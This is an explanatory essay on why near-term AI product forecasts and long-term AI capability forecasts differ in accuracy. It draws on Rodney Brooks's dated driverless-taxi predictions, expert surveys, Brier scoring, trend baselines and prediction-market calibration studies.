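# Why near-term product forecasts and long-term capability forecasts about AI differ in accuracy

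## What is predicted and how a prediction is scored

A capability forecast is a prediction of what the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, whether or not anyone sells or uses them. A product forecast is a prediction that a particular kind of AI product or service will be on sale and working by some date. People who forecast AI products well have often dismissed large jumps in what AI can do, and people who foresaw those jumps have often been wrong about products.

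On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Many readers thought this very pessimistic. By mid-2026 Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, was still trying to grow from five major cities to ten, and Brooks marked the prediction correct eighteen months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a capability forecast, from a survey that AI researchers answered in the autumn of 2023. The pooled answers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem within 27 years, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward). AI did so after three years, when OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes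 problem, in September 2026. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

### Horizon and object

The phrases "near-term product" and "long-term capability" each combine a horizon with an object. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. The object is what is being forecast, which can be a capability, a product, adoption (how many people or firms will use a technology, or how much money it will earn), or an effect on the wider economy. Any object can be forecast at any horizon. Brooks's taxi forecast was a long-term product forecast because it was about a date ten years away, and many people make near-term capability forecasts, such as for next December.

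Most of the questions in the grid below are real, but the one-year taxi question and both questions about economic effects are made up. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports a survey that asked 421 people, around the start of 2025, how AI would score by the end of that year on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The benchmarks included RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems. The survey also asked about the revenue of AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) collected longer-term forecasts from 339 experts on questions such as the share of American work hours in which AI will assist by 2030.

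| Object | About one year ahead | Five years ahead or more |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What will be the best score on RE-Bench by 31 December 2025? | By what year will AI be able to solve a Millennium Prize problem? |
| Product | Will Waymo carry passengers in ten major US cities by the end of 2026? | Asked in 2018: will driverless taxis run in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028? |
| Adoption | What will OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together be earning at the end of 2025? | What share of US work hours will AI assist in 2030? |
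| Economic effect | Will US output per hour worked grow by more than 4% next year? | Will US output per hour worked double in any ten years before 2045? |

The usual comparison is between a product question in the left-hand column and a capability question in the right-hand one. These questions differ in both horizon and object, so comparing them can't show which difference lowers accuracy. Accuracy should fall from left to right in every row if the horizon is responsible, and should differ between rows in the same column if the object is.

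Some evidence suggests that accuracy varies with what is being predicted. The research group Epoch AI scored the AI Digest survey after the year ended. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. In the same survey, over the same one-year horizon, the median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year and the result was $30.4 billion. The direction of error also varies. An older tally from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and, if anything, slightly overestimated economic indicators.

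Forecasters can also predict a different event from the one they were asked about without noticing. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could do the same for every *occupation*. They told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Nobody knows why the dates for two such similar events were about seventy years apart. One possibility they raise is that people asked about occupations imagined employers actually replacing workers, despite the instruction.

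### Forecast formats

A point forecast is a single best guess, like the 40% for FrontierMath. A probability forecast states how likely an event is to happen. For example, the median expert in Tetlock and Karger's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Unlike a point forecast, an interval shows how uncertain the forecaster is. Two people can both forecast 40% even if one expects the true value to be within five percentage points of that and the other would not be surprised by 10% or 90%.

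Forecasts of dates are harder to pin down, because the answer depends on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of a year and a probability from each researcher, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. Half of the researchers were given probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and supplied the years; the other half were given years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years out) and supplied the probabilities. The two formats produced different forecasts, though in principle they should agree. For machines that outperform people at every task, researchers who supplied years put even odds at 17 years away, and those who supplied probabilities put them at 34. The published figures weight the two formats equally because there is no evidence on which is more accurate, so a headline figure like "27 years" is less certain than it looks.

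Brooks uses his own format, "no earlier than" a given year, sometimes with a "by" year added. Without a "by" year, a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, so it is correct whether the fiftieth city gets its taxis in 2028 or in 2060.

### Resolution

Resolution means deciding, by a stated rule, whether a forecast event happened. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old long-range forecasts to score and found that many could not be scored. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to resolve, because a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else might or might not count.

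Even careful wording leaves room for dispute about how to score a prediction. The RE-Bench question specified all seven original tasks, but the score used to settle it covered only five. Brooks had meant "really driverless" in 2018, and Waymo's cars have remote staff who can, for instance, tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. He later decided to count such services anyway, which made his own prediction easier to refute. A generous reading helps him on another prediction, that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts large language models as that thing, while admitting that he had no idea in 2018 what it would be. A strict judge could mark the prediction wrong, because large language models are a form of deep learning.

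Capability questions are hard to score because no one can directly observe when a task becomes feasible. The researchers' survey counted a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". People can observe only a demonstration, which may come well after that point. If AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, the task was feasible by 2026 at the latest, and the 27-year estimate was off by at least as much as it seems.

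### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the share of such events that happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. The same test works for ranges: 80% intervals should contain the truth about 80% of the time. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, 76.5% of the respondents' 80% intervals for FrontierMath held the true value, which is close. For revenue the share was 57.7%. (That second figure needs some care. All 111 revenue intervals were about the same number, so this was one surprise that many people shared, and it says less about calibration than 111 separate questions would.)

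The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance that an AI system will pass some test by December, and Ben gives 60%. If the system passes, Ana scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it fails, Ana scores 0.01 and Ben scores 0.36. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

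One event is very little evidence of who forecasts better, even though Ben scores far better on this one. Imagine ten such events, with Ana saying 10% and Ben 60% each time, and only one of the ten happening. Ana's average score is then 0.09, which is better than Ben's 0.34. Ana was right about how rare such events are, but everybody remembers the one that happened, which makes her look foolish. This matters for AI because a few spectacular events dominate people's memory of who was right.

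Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *q* but announces *p*, the score she should expect is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so she does best by stating the probability she believes. The first term is the same whatever she forecasts. It is largest when *q* is one half and tiny when *q* is near 0 or 1, so a forecaster can get a good average score by answering only questions with obvious answers.

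### Two baselines

Muehlhauser makes the same complaint about calibration, since anyone can be perfectly calibrated by repeatedly giving 50% to heads on a fair coin. A score is informative only when it can be compared with the score of an effortless method. To add anything, someone forecasting AI has to beat two such methods, one that predicts today's value won't change and one that extends the past rate of change.

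In the one-year survey, assuming no change was more accurate than the median forecast on one question and much less accurate on another. The first question asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure started at about 0.4% and ended at about 0.6%, while the median forecast was 2%. The other question concerned the best score on FrontierMath, which was 2% when the survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. The final score was 40.7%, so assuming no change even from 24% gives an error of nearly 17 points, while the median forecaster missed by less than one.

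For revenue, the survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion. Many of those who explained their forecasts expected revenue to keep doubling or tripling each year, which would give $9 billion to $14 billion. Starting from a more up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion, the same rule gives at most about $19 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, within the range of these estimates. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so the median forecast was much more accurate than assuming no change and about as accurate as extending the trend.

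Extrapolating a trend takes some judgement, because the forecaster has to choose which stretch of the past to extend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own predictions along with other people's and found that many of his were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older pace. He often predicted something in between, but the faster pace continued.

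For an event that can happen only once, such as the first AI solution of a famous problem, a forecast of "nothing changes" predicts that the event won't happen this year, which is wrong only in the year it happens.

### What "discontinuous" can mean

Both baselines do badly when progress is discontinuous. People use that word in two senses, one of which is a break in a measured trend. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a time horizon for AI models, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. (This is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast.) *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland had cut their estimates of the METR time horizon's doubling time from about 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models were keeping to the faster trend that began in 2024. Shortening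 the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months raises growth in the METR time horizon from about 4.5-fold to 8-fold a year. Part of the revision came from a new version of METR's measure, so an apparent break in a trend can partly reflect a change in how progress is measured.

The word can also mean that a smooth trend has crossed a threshold where the result becomes useful or people notice it. Suppose that the METR time horizon doubles every four months, starting from 30 minutes, and that a firm has work it can only hand over in four-hour pieces. The firm has no use for the system until the horizon reaches four hours a year later, even though the trend stays the same throughout. Famous mathematical problems also have such a threshold, because a partial proof doesn't make the news. By Todd's figures, the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, but AI had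 solved no Millennium Prize problems until that same September.

Any forecast that extends the old trend fails when the trend breaks. When a threshold is crossed instead, forecasters miss it only if they don't know where it lies or were following headlines rather than measurements. Some cases fit neither description well. For example, o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release, when there was hardly a trend to break.

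There are four competing explanations for why product forecasters and capability forecasters differ in accuracy. The first is that people's accuracy falls the further ahead they look, whatever they are predicting. The second is that inventing a thing and deploying it take different lengths of time, so people with a good sense of one pace misjudge the other. The third is that capability follows fairly steady trends, which people misread and then experience as jumps. The fourth is that commentators predict what their audiences reward, and audiences seldom reward accuracy.

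## First view: accuracy falls with distance in time

The simplest explanation is that AI products and capabilities are equally hard to forecast over the same period, and accuracy depends only on how far ahead the forecast is. Claims about products usually concern the next year or two, while claims about capability often concern the next few decades. On this view, someone who was right about which gadgets would sell and wrong about machine intelligence did worse on the second forecast because it was about a more distant time.

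This view can also explain why some people foresaw the jumps and then got products wrong. So many people have guessed about AI in the distant future that some were bound to be right. If distance makes such guesses mostly luck, those who guessed right should have no advantage in forecasting anything else, including products.

### How errors grow

Suppose that a quantity doubles every seven months. It grows about 3.3-fold in a year and about 380-fold in five. If it doubles every four months instead, it grows 8-fold in a year and about 33,000-fold in five. A forecaster who assumes seven months when the truth is four is too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year, which might pass for a decent forecast, and by a factor of 86 after five. In general, someone who assumes a doubling time of *a* months when the true one is *b* will be wrong about the level *t* months ahead by a factor of

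2^(t/b − t/a).

The exponent grows in proportion to *t*, so the error grows exponentially. Even a modest revision to the doubling time therefore has a large effect on a long-range forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their estimate of the doubling time of the METR time horizon from about 5.5 months to as little as 4. Using 4 months instead of 5.5 makes a five-year forecast 17 times as high.

The date at which the quantity reaches a fixed level is far less sensitive to the doubling time. Ten doublings, which multiply the starting value by 1,024, take 70 months at the slower pace and 40 at the faster, so the forecaster expects the event two and a half years late. The two waiting times stay in the ratio 7 to 4 however many doublings the level requires. A forecast of the quantity in 2030 can therefore be wildly wrong when a forecast of the year it reaches a given level is only somewhat wrong.

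Accuracy follows another pattern on yes-or-no questions with a deadline. If the question is whether the ten doublings will be complete within three years, both growth rates imply "no". If the deadline is six years, both imply "yes". A forecaster with the wrong growth rate answers both questions correctly and fails only if the deadline falls between 40 and 70 months. Her accuracy depends on how close the deadline is to the event, so it can improve as the deadline moves further into the future.

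Real growth isn't perfectly steady, which adds a second source of error. Suppose that yearly growth, measured in doublings, varies independently around a fixed average with standard deviation *s*, and that a forecaster estimates the average from *m* past years. The surprises of the next *t* years add ts² to the variance of her forecast. Her estimate of the average is also off, with variance s²/m, and because she applies the same estimate *t* times this adds t²s²/m. The total is

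s²(t + t²/m).

With five years of data and a standard deviation of half a doubling, a forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.5 one year ahead, 3 at five years and 7 at ten. The t² term accounts for most of the error at long range, and it is largest when the record is short.

The trend may also end. If it has a 10% chance of ending each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting one year, a 59% chance of lasting five and a 35% chance of lasting ten.

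### Old technology forecasts

If accuracy falls this much with distance in time, the effect should appear in forecasts about every kind of technology. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared old forecasts with what later happened and tested nine attributes that might explain their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence. The project had 310 forecasts that could be checked, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

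*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates from that work as about 38–39% for forecasts one to ten years ahead and only 14% for forecasts eleven or more years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon, on either side of the stated year. The distant forecasts did much worse even though this rule allowed them larger errors. A fifteen-year forecast could miss by four and a half years, while a two-year forecast had to be right to within about seven months.

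However, forecasts for one to five years and for six to ten years succeeded about equally often, so the decline in these figures isn't steady. A constant error in judging the pace of progress would produce this pattern, because the date would then be off by a constant proportion of the wait, as with the 70 and 40 months above. Something else must reduce accuracy after ten years. Perhaps only a long wait leaves time for trends to end or sponsors to lose interest.

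Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts, while expert forecasts included the largest number of events that eventually happened. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, but couldn't explain why from their data.

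Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable result at a longer horizon. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. At least four of a panel of ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rating was 0.76.

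Most of the difference between 0.76 and 14% probably comes from what counted as success. Kott and Perconti mostly tested whether a technology would arrive, and they accepted a forecast if a tested system, even an experimental one, existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020. A weapon that appeared in 2003 therefore counted as a success. Fye and colleagues tested whether a technology would arrive on time. Under their 30% rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would have succeeded only if the weapon appeared between about 2013 and 2027.

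The 0.76 also leaves out technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, an omission that matters a great deal for AI. Kott and Perconti scored only the technologies that people had predicted, which they call a "profound limitation". A writer who listed five sensible weapons and dismissed the idea of machines that write software would not score lower for the dismissal.

### Why such studies settle little

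Muehlhauser looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and was discouraged by what he found. He lists both of these studies among those with serious defects. Two of his complaints, vague wording and the lack of a simple baseline for comparison, also apply to short-term forecasts, but others get worse as forecasts extend further into the future.

Even a precise old forecast can be impossible to check, because the right statistics may not exist decades later. One forecaster predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers who tried to score this forecast found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000.

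Past forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. When a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti therefore had to rewrite the prediction to say that the technology would be available.

Muehlhauser also found no sign that the people behind the best-known long-range exercises, or their funders, ever checked the results. Forecasters who don't expect anyone to check have little reason to try hard, so their record may understate how accurate careful forecasters could be.

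Muehlhauser's complaint about causes is the most relevant here. Fye and colleagues found that distant forecasts were less accurate, but they did not show that distance was the reason, because nobody assigned horizons to forecasters at random. People who look fifteen years ahead may choose different subjects, use different methods, and write for different readers than people who look two years ahead. Muehlhauser also doubted that results from past exercises would carry over to forecasters with different questions and better training.

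Muehlhauser tried to get better evidence by funding new research. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. Mullins had worked on the original study and on an extension that, by New Space Economy's count, covered 1,055 forecasts. Muehlhauser found the new results hard to learn from too, partly for the same reasons.

The choice of questions can also hide the effect of distance in time. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviewed predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff made when investigating grants, and reported that longer horizons did not hurt accuracy. That could mean the staff are good at long-range forecasting, or that they ask easier questions about distant dates.

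### Political forecasts over 25 years

One study avoids several of these problems because its forecasters gave probabilities in answer to fixed questions. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or other actors would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

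The table gives their average Brier scores, along with the score for assuming that nothing would change. Assuming no change means giving every event a probability of zero, so the resulting score is the share of events that happened.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: all forecasters | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear status: assume no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
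| Borders: all forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: assume no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Scores got worse with distance in time on both subjects, as the first view predicts. But much of the decline happened because more events occur in 25 years than in 5, which makes the questions harder for any method. The forecasters' advantage over a rule that always predicts no change did not shrink steadily with time. On borders, their error was 60% of the no-change rule's error at 5 years, 54% at 10 and 65% at 25. On nuclear status, they did slightly worse than the rule at 5 years and far better at 10 and 25.

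Specialists in nuclear proliferation did particularly well. They gave an average probability of 58% to the events that happened within five years, and 72% to those that happened within 25. For events that didn't happen, their averages were 3% and 9%. They could still tell the likely countries from the unlikely ones 25 years ahead. The long deadline makes this easier, since a forecaster who correctly expects Pakistan to test a bomb doesn't need to know the year.

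Accuracy also depended on the subject. Each added year increased error about two and a half times as much for forecasts about borders as for forecasts about nuclear status, and specialists in border disputes were no more accurate than anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable body of knowledge explains secession.

Forecasters did seem to make one reasoning error over long horizons. If an event has a constant probability *f* in each period, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 20% chance in five years should therefore become 36% in ten years and 67% in twenty-five. Forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more tended to raise their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula implies. They may have stuck too closely to their first number, or they may have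 expected the risk to decline.

The study is small, and its design favoured the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose variables that change slowly, and 65% of the answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country. The results show that useful forecasts 25 years ahead are possible on some subjects. They don't show how common such subjects are, and AI, unlike the study's variables, does not change slowly.

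An older claim from the same project is that the accuracy of expert forecasts falls to chance for events about five years away. Muehlhauser checked the numbers in Tetlock's 2005 book and found that accuracy fell toward chance, but by less than he had assumed from hearing the claim repeated.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets provide far more data, but over much shorter horizons. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so people commonly read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket.

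Le's measure is a slope that relates the odds implied by a contract's price to the actual odds of the event. A slope of 1 means people can take prices at face value, and a higher slope usually means prices are too close to 50%. The average slope on Kalshi was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before closing. At a slope of 1.32, events priced at 70 cents happen about 75% of the time, if there is no general bias towards "yes" or "no".

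So calibration gets worse with distance, but because forecasts become too cautious. The change also depends on the subject. For trades made more than a month ahead, the slope was 1.73 for politics and a nearly perfect 0.96 for entertainment. Le put all of those trades in one group, so the results can't show how calibration changes over several years.

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues covered a wider range in a study published in PNAS in October 2026, using about a million questions from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their main finding, that the forecasts were well calibrated overall. The abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, also claims that calibration "emerges early", while information is still scarce. The published abstract that Tabarrok quotes doesn't include that claim.

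Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, makes the same objection as Muehlhauser, that perfectly calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. So even if prices are well calibrated long before the event, accuracy may still fall with distance in time, as the first view holds.

The objection becomes clearer when the Brier score is split into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration + uncertainty − discrimination.

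Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. In Tetlock and colleagues' nuclear questions, miscalibration was nearly the same for specialists (0.002) and everyone else (0.003). Discrimination was 0.046 for specialists and 0.023 for the others, which accounts for nearly all of the specialists' advantage. Distance in time could likewise destroy discrimination without affecting calibration, because forecasters who know nothing specific about the distant future can still give sensible base rates. Good calibration at long range is therefore compatible with the first view.

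The market study also found that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in technology and military conflict and underestimated them in elections (Belizovsky 2026, *Study from Tel Aviv University*).

### Where distance is not enough

Horizon alone doesn't explain the gap, because forecasts that look equally far ahead often differ in accuracy. Kott and Perconti's military forecasts all concerned 2020, yet those about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87 and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. They cite a similar result from Albright, who reviewed predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Brooks's ten-year forecast about driverless taxis also held up.

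Forecasts about AI have also been badly wrong at short range, such as the one-year revenue forecasts that were about half the true figure. The researchers who expected a Millennium Prize solution to take decades seem to have erred because they were forecasting far ahead, but the event they misjudged was only three years away.

A defender of the first view could reply that distance should be measured by the amount of change rather than by calendar time. A quantity that doubles every four months changes as much in one year as one that doubles every two years does in six, so a one-year forecast about AI may in effect be a long-range forecast. This probably explains why AI is harder to forecast than the population of France, but it doesn't explain why the AI Digest survey's forecasts were so much more accurate for FrontierMath than for revenue over the same year.

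Distance in time also doesn't explain the direction of the errors. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too early as too late, as one would expect if distance only made people less certain. But recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, and Brooks's critics expected driverless taxis too soon.

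## Second view: inventing and deploying take different lengths of time

Errors in opposite directions are easier to explain if getting an AI system to do something new and getting large numbers of people to rely on it take different lengths of time. Someone who knows one process well may assume that the other moves at the same pace. A researcher who sees a striking result every few months then expects driverless taxis in every city soon, while an engineer who has spent decades putting robots into factories doubts that much can change by next year.

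### Time scales and stages

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks described four speeds. A research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, but some take far longer. By his count, neural networks took about sixty years to get from simple models of a neuron to today's large language models. Once a technique works in the laboratory, researchers rush in and improve it every six months or so. Hype also spreads quickly. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried advertisements for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), but a year later nearly every bus with an AI advertisement did.

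Deployment is much slower. Brooks estimates that software takes twenty years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass use. Copying software costs nothing, but many firms wait to see how others get on, or don't want to change how they work. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969 and a free version, Linux, appeared in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt Linux until 2012. Hardware takes longer. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich, and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. The night before he wrote the essay, he took a Waymo taxi toward home, though it dropped him somewhere else. Reshaping an economy takes longest. Brooks says technologies such as domestic electricity and container shipping did so only after more than fifty years of large-scale use.

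According to Brooks, people make the mistake of confusing these time scales. They see how fast research and hype are moving and predict that products, or the whole economy, will change as fast.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "invention" for new AI methods, "innovation" for products built on them, "adoption" for one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and "diffusion" for the wider spread of its use. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan used programming as an example. Large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the innovation, and people who make simple apps with it are early adopters.

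Different factors limit the speed of each stage. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve through a feedback loop, in which better cars can drive in more places and so collect better data, but this has taken over two decades. Crashes can do serious harm, so developers could expand only a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

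Diffusion also depends on how quickly organisations change. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a sudden jump in capability doesn't count against their view. In a later reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Their example is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo about what 2026 would look like. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about its social effects were mostly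 in the wrong direction, which he has conceded.

### Why products need more to go right

A demonstration has to work once, while a product has to meet many conditions at the same time. A driverless taxi service needs cars that drive safely, permission to operate, enough vehicles, staff to rescue the ones that get stuck, and passengers whose fares cover the cost. Suppose that each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of being in place by some date, independently of the others. The chance that all five are in place is

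0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A forecaster who considers the conditions for a product's success one at a time will be too confident, because each condition looks likely on its own. If there are five independent conditions, each needs a chance of about 87% for the product to have even odds of success. With ten such conditions at 80% each, the chance of success is about 11%.

The conditions are rarely independent. If the cars drive well, regulators are more likely to approve them and investors are more likely to pay for thousands more. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first condition by the chance of each later one given that the earlier ones hold. If the first has an 80% chance and each of the other four then has a 95% chance, the chance that all five hold is 65%. Multiplying is easy to abuse, because anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more steps and forgetting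 that success at one makes the next more likely.

A new capability often needs only one of several approaches to work. If five research groups try different methods, each with an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A forecaster who has learned to doubt every individual plan may therefore doubt a breakthrough that is actually likely, while one who sees the many routes to the breakthrough may forget that a product based on it needs everything to go right at once. This would explain why people who are good at one kind of forecast are often bad at the other.

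In January 2026 Brooks used the conjunction argument against makers of humanoid robots, listing twelve things that anyone who believes their promises would have to accept together. According to the list, the robots have not demonstrated any practical work, can't get up after a fall and run for only minutes on a battery, yet one chief executive expects them to be in 10% of American homes by 2030.

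Some problems appear only after deployment. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. This procedure had worked well in smaller power cuts, but during one in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark lights. The requests piled up, waiting cars blocked junctions, and the company suspended the service.

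### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks explains in *My Dated Predictions* (2018) that he started publishing dated forecasts because he thought people underestimate how long adoption takes after a successful demonstration. He labels his forecasts "no earlier than" a date, "by" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050, when he would be 95. He reviews the list every January and marks each date that has passed as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

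| Prediction made in January 2018 | Brooks's date | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo operates in 14 cities |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo has offered something close to this in San Francisco since about 2024 |
| A major city reserves an area for driverless cars | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | No city has announced plans |
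| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Their share was under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No robot does even one of the tasks reliably |
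| A robot that carries a parcel from van to hallway | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use 2028 | No plausible demonstration yet |
| Popular press starts saying the deep learning era is over | By 2020 | Brooks marked this correct |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts large language models |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |

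In an early scorecard, Brooks marked 14 predictions as accurate and one as too pessimistic. He had predicted that investors would not realise before 2021 that a start-up needs more than deep learning applied to a new field, and he later admitted that he wrote this out of frustration with them. By January 2023 he thought things would go even more slowly than he had predicted, and Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* quotes him as saying that driverless taxis were "decades away from profitability". In mid-2026 he had 19 predictions left to settle, five of them "not in my lifetime". The tally somewhat overstates his accuracy, because a "no earlier than" prediction is hard to get wrong.

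Brooks's taxi prediction is less certain than he thought in mid-2026, when he marked it correct. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. But *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported at the beginning of September that Waymo was already in 14. If Waymo keeps adding the same number of cities each month, it will have about 32 at the end of 2027 and Brooks will be right. If the number keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it will pass 50 around the middle of 2027 and he will be wrong. Steady addition seems more likely, because every new city needs its own vehicles, depots and staff, and Waymo is still expanding within the cities it already serves. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported one such expansion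 in October.

Brooks was too pessimistic about when a driverless taxi service would first resemble an ordinary one. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. He left the prediction open, partly because remote staff help the cars and Waymo doesn't always stop where passengers want. Brooks has since decided to count services with remote staff towards the 50 cities. By that standard, the inconvenient stops are the only remaining reason to leave the 2032 prediction open.

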